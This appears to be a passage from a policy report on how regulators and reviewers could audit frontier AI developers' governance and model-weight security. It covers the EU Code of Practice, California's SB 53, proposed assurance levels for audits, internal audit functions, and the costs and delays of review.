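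Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary code published in July 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta is not on the list, so it has to show compliance another way.

The Code's eighth commitment covers three organizational matters:

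- **Responsibilities.** A signatory normally satisfies this part if a board committee oversees systemic risk, the executives who run research and products manage it, a separate executive monitors it, and someone such as a head of internal audit reports to the board on whether the measures are adequate.
- **Resources.** The company's management bodies must oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to the people with these responsibilities. The amounts must be appropriate to the risks, but the Code gives no figures.
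- **Risk culture.** Signatories must promote a "healthy risk culture". The Code's examples of evidence include anonymous surveys in which staff are comfortable raising concerns, reporting channels that people use and managers act on, and no retaliation against people who inform the authorities.

A reviewer should ask Anthropic how it meets the requirement that the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. Its Responsible Scaling Officer has also been its chief science officer, though Anthropic may have given the monitoring role to someone else, and the Code allows other arrangements.

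The parts on resources and culture are harder to enforce. The commitment only lists examples of evidence of a healthy culture, so a developer could lack several and still comply. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret the commitment, provides a detailed checklist for responsibilities but only implementation priorities for resources and culture.

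Signatories to the Code must check at least every six months who is authorized to use unreleased weights, and must keep track of key decisions about risk so that they can show them to the AI Office on request. The AI Office could therefore ask a signatory for its last two access checks and compare them with existing accounts.

The main weakness is timing. Signatories must give the AI Office a full report on a model, including its security, by the time they put it on the market, or sometimes up to 15 business days later, but the weights exist well before then. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic was using Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A reviewer who waits for the report will miss the training run and the weeks of internal use that follow.

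Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside AI developers. Martino Lena supports such access but argues that it isn't enough, because companies choose what counts as a conclusive safety test and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these choices. The same problem arises in security when a developer decides which findings count as closed.

### What California requires

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers weight security and the internal governance that makes sure staff carry it out. Developers may redact the published version to protect trade secrets or security, but they must keep the unredacted text for five years.

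Delaney and colleagues note that the law sets no minimum standard for the plan, so a developer could comply by publishing a weak one and following it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York's law is almost identical and that Illinois has passed one too.

A published framework is still useful to a reviewer, who can turn each promise in it into a request for evidence. If a developer says that two people approve every grant of access, the reviewer can ask for records of the last fifty grants, including how long each approver took. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how one document can address both the EU Code and SB 53, with headings for responsibilities, resources and risk culture, but a developer could fill in those headings without changing anything its engineers do.

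*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the thinking behind SB 53: companies design their own practices and disclose evidence, and government bodies check their claims. So far the checking is much less developed. According to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), no California law requires developers to be audited. One new law creates a voluntary system of state-approved verifiers, with criteria due by May 2027, and another requires AI auditors to register from 2029.

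This may change. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up this work and recommend further measures. The proposals include placing independent verifiers inside frontier developers, according to *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (Newsroom America, 2026). On November 18, his office announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Binding rules would probably need new legislation, and Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January. The US Justice Department has a task force that targets state AI laws, including California's.

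### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and actual practice |
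| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Negligence, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas they examine | Problems elsewhere, and long-running concealment |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Very sophisticated deception, such as collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

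They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-1 is too weak for judging security culture. An auditor at that level would see the two signatures on each access request and take the company's word that the approvers had read it. At AAL-2, auditors read decision records and logs of concerns that staff raised with their superiors, and interview people in several departments about how decisions really get made. The five requests above are roughly a small version of an AAL-2 audit, limited to security.

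AAL-3 would let auditors review exceptions and other major decisions as they happen. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027, and AAL-4 by late 2027, if companies and funders invested heavily. Several people behind the proposal work for organizations that assess AI models, so they could gain from more auditing. They describe what each level would miss, which makes the proposal more credible, but the levels are still mostly a design that nobody has tested at full scale.

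### Auditors who report to the board

A developer can also set up an internal audit function, a team that checks the company's own controls and reports directly to the board, so that executives have less opportunity to soften its findings. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares several designs. Audits of governance, such as who can override a refusal, are fairly cheap, cause little delay and stay valid for longer than tests of models. Audits of the systems around a model, including weight protection, cost more and go out of date faster, but they show whether controls work in practice.

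The audit team can include employees, outside contractors or both. Employees create less risk of leaks, but outsiders are more independent. A mixture seems the best compromise, with an internal head of audit who controls access and brings in specialists when needed. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that developers release a major model about every 110 days, so a yearly audit could be three releases behind.

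A reviewer could ask for two years of internal audit reports on access to model weights and check what managers did about each finding. Internal auditors can make an outside reviewer's work much faster, but they can't replace it, because the company employs or hires them and its founders may dominate the board. Internal audit is standard at listed companies, so Anthropic will probably have such a team if it goes public, but a team that examines only the accounts wouldn't help a reviewer assess security.

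### Secrecy, cost and delay

A developer could object that every reviewer is another potential insider threat. This is a good objection, since a collection of unrepaired flaws would be very valuable to a spy. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors sign nondisclosure agreements, work on site or on monitored company devices, and each see only part of the material. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers send regulators a confidential annex with their records on insider threats, such as security violations and the number of people at each level of access.

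These precautions reduce the risk of a leak but don't remove it, particularly if one auditor works for several competitors. But much of what the reviewer needs isn't technical. She can learn who won an argument about access, and how long a repair took, even if the names of the systems are blacked out. Developers could also benefit from granting access. Anthropic complained that RAND had assessed it without access to its internal systems, and a review with that access would address the complaint.

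The financial cost is small for a leading developer. A $1 million audit would equal 0.005 percent of a $20 billion yearly compute budget. The larger burden is on the engineers who protect the weights, since they are also the people who can answer the questions. If the requests took them 300 hours, the developer would lose about two people's work for a month. Most of the records should already exist, however, and if a developer has to reconstruct its list of exceptions from memory, that is itself important evidence about its security culture.

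Delay is the hardest objection, because a three-week wait could matter in a close race. Developers plan large training runs well in advance, so a reviewer can often work while engineers prepare the run. Keeping records current between runs would also shorten the review. But a reviewer who finds a serious problem has to be able to delay the run, and an unreviewed competitor would then gain time. Applying the same rule to every domestic developer would remove much of that disadvantage, but not the part from foreign competitors.
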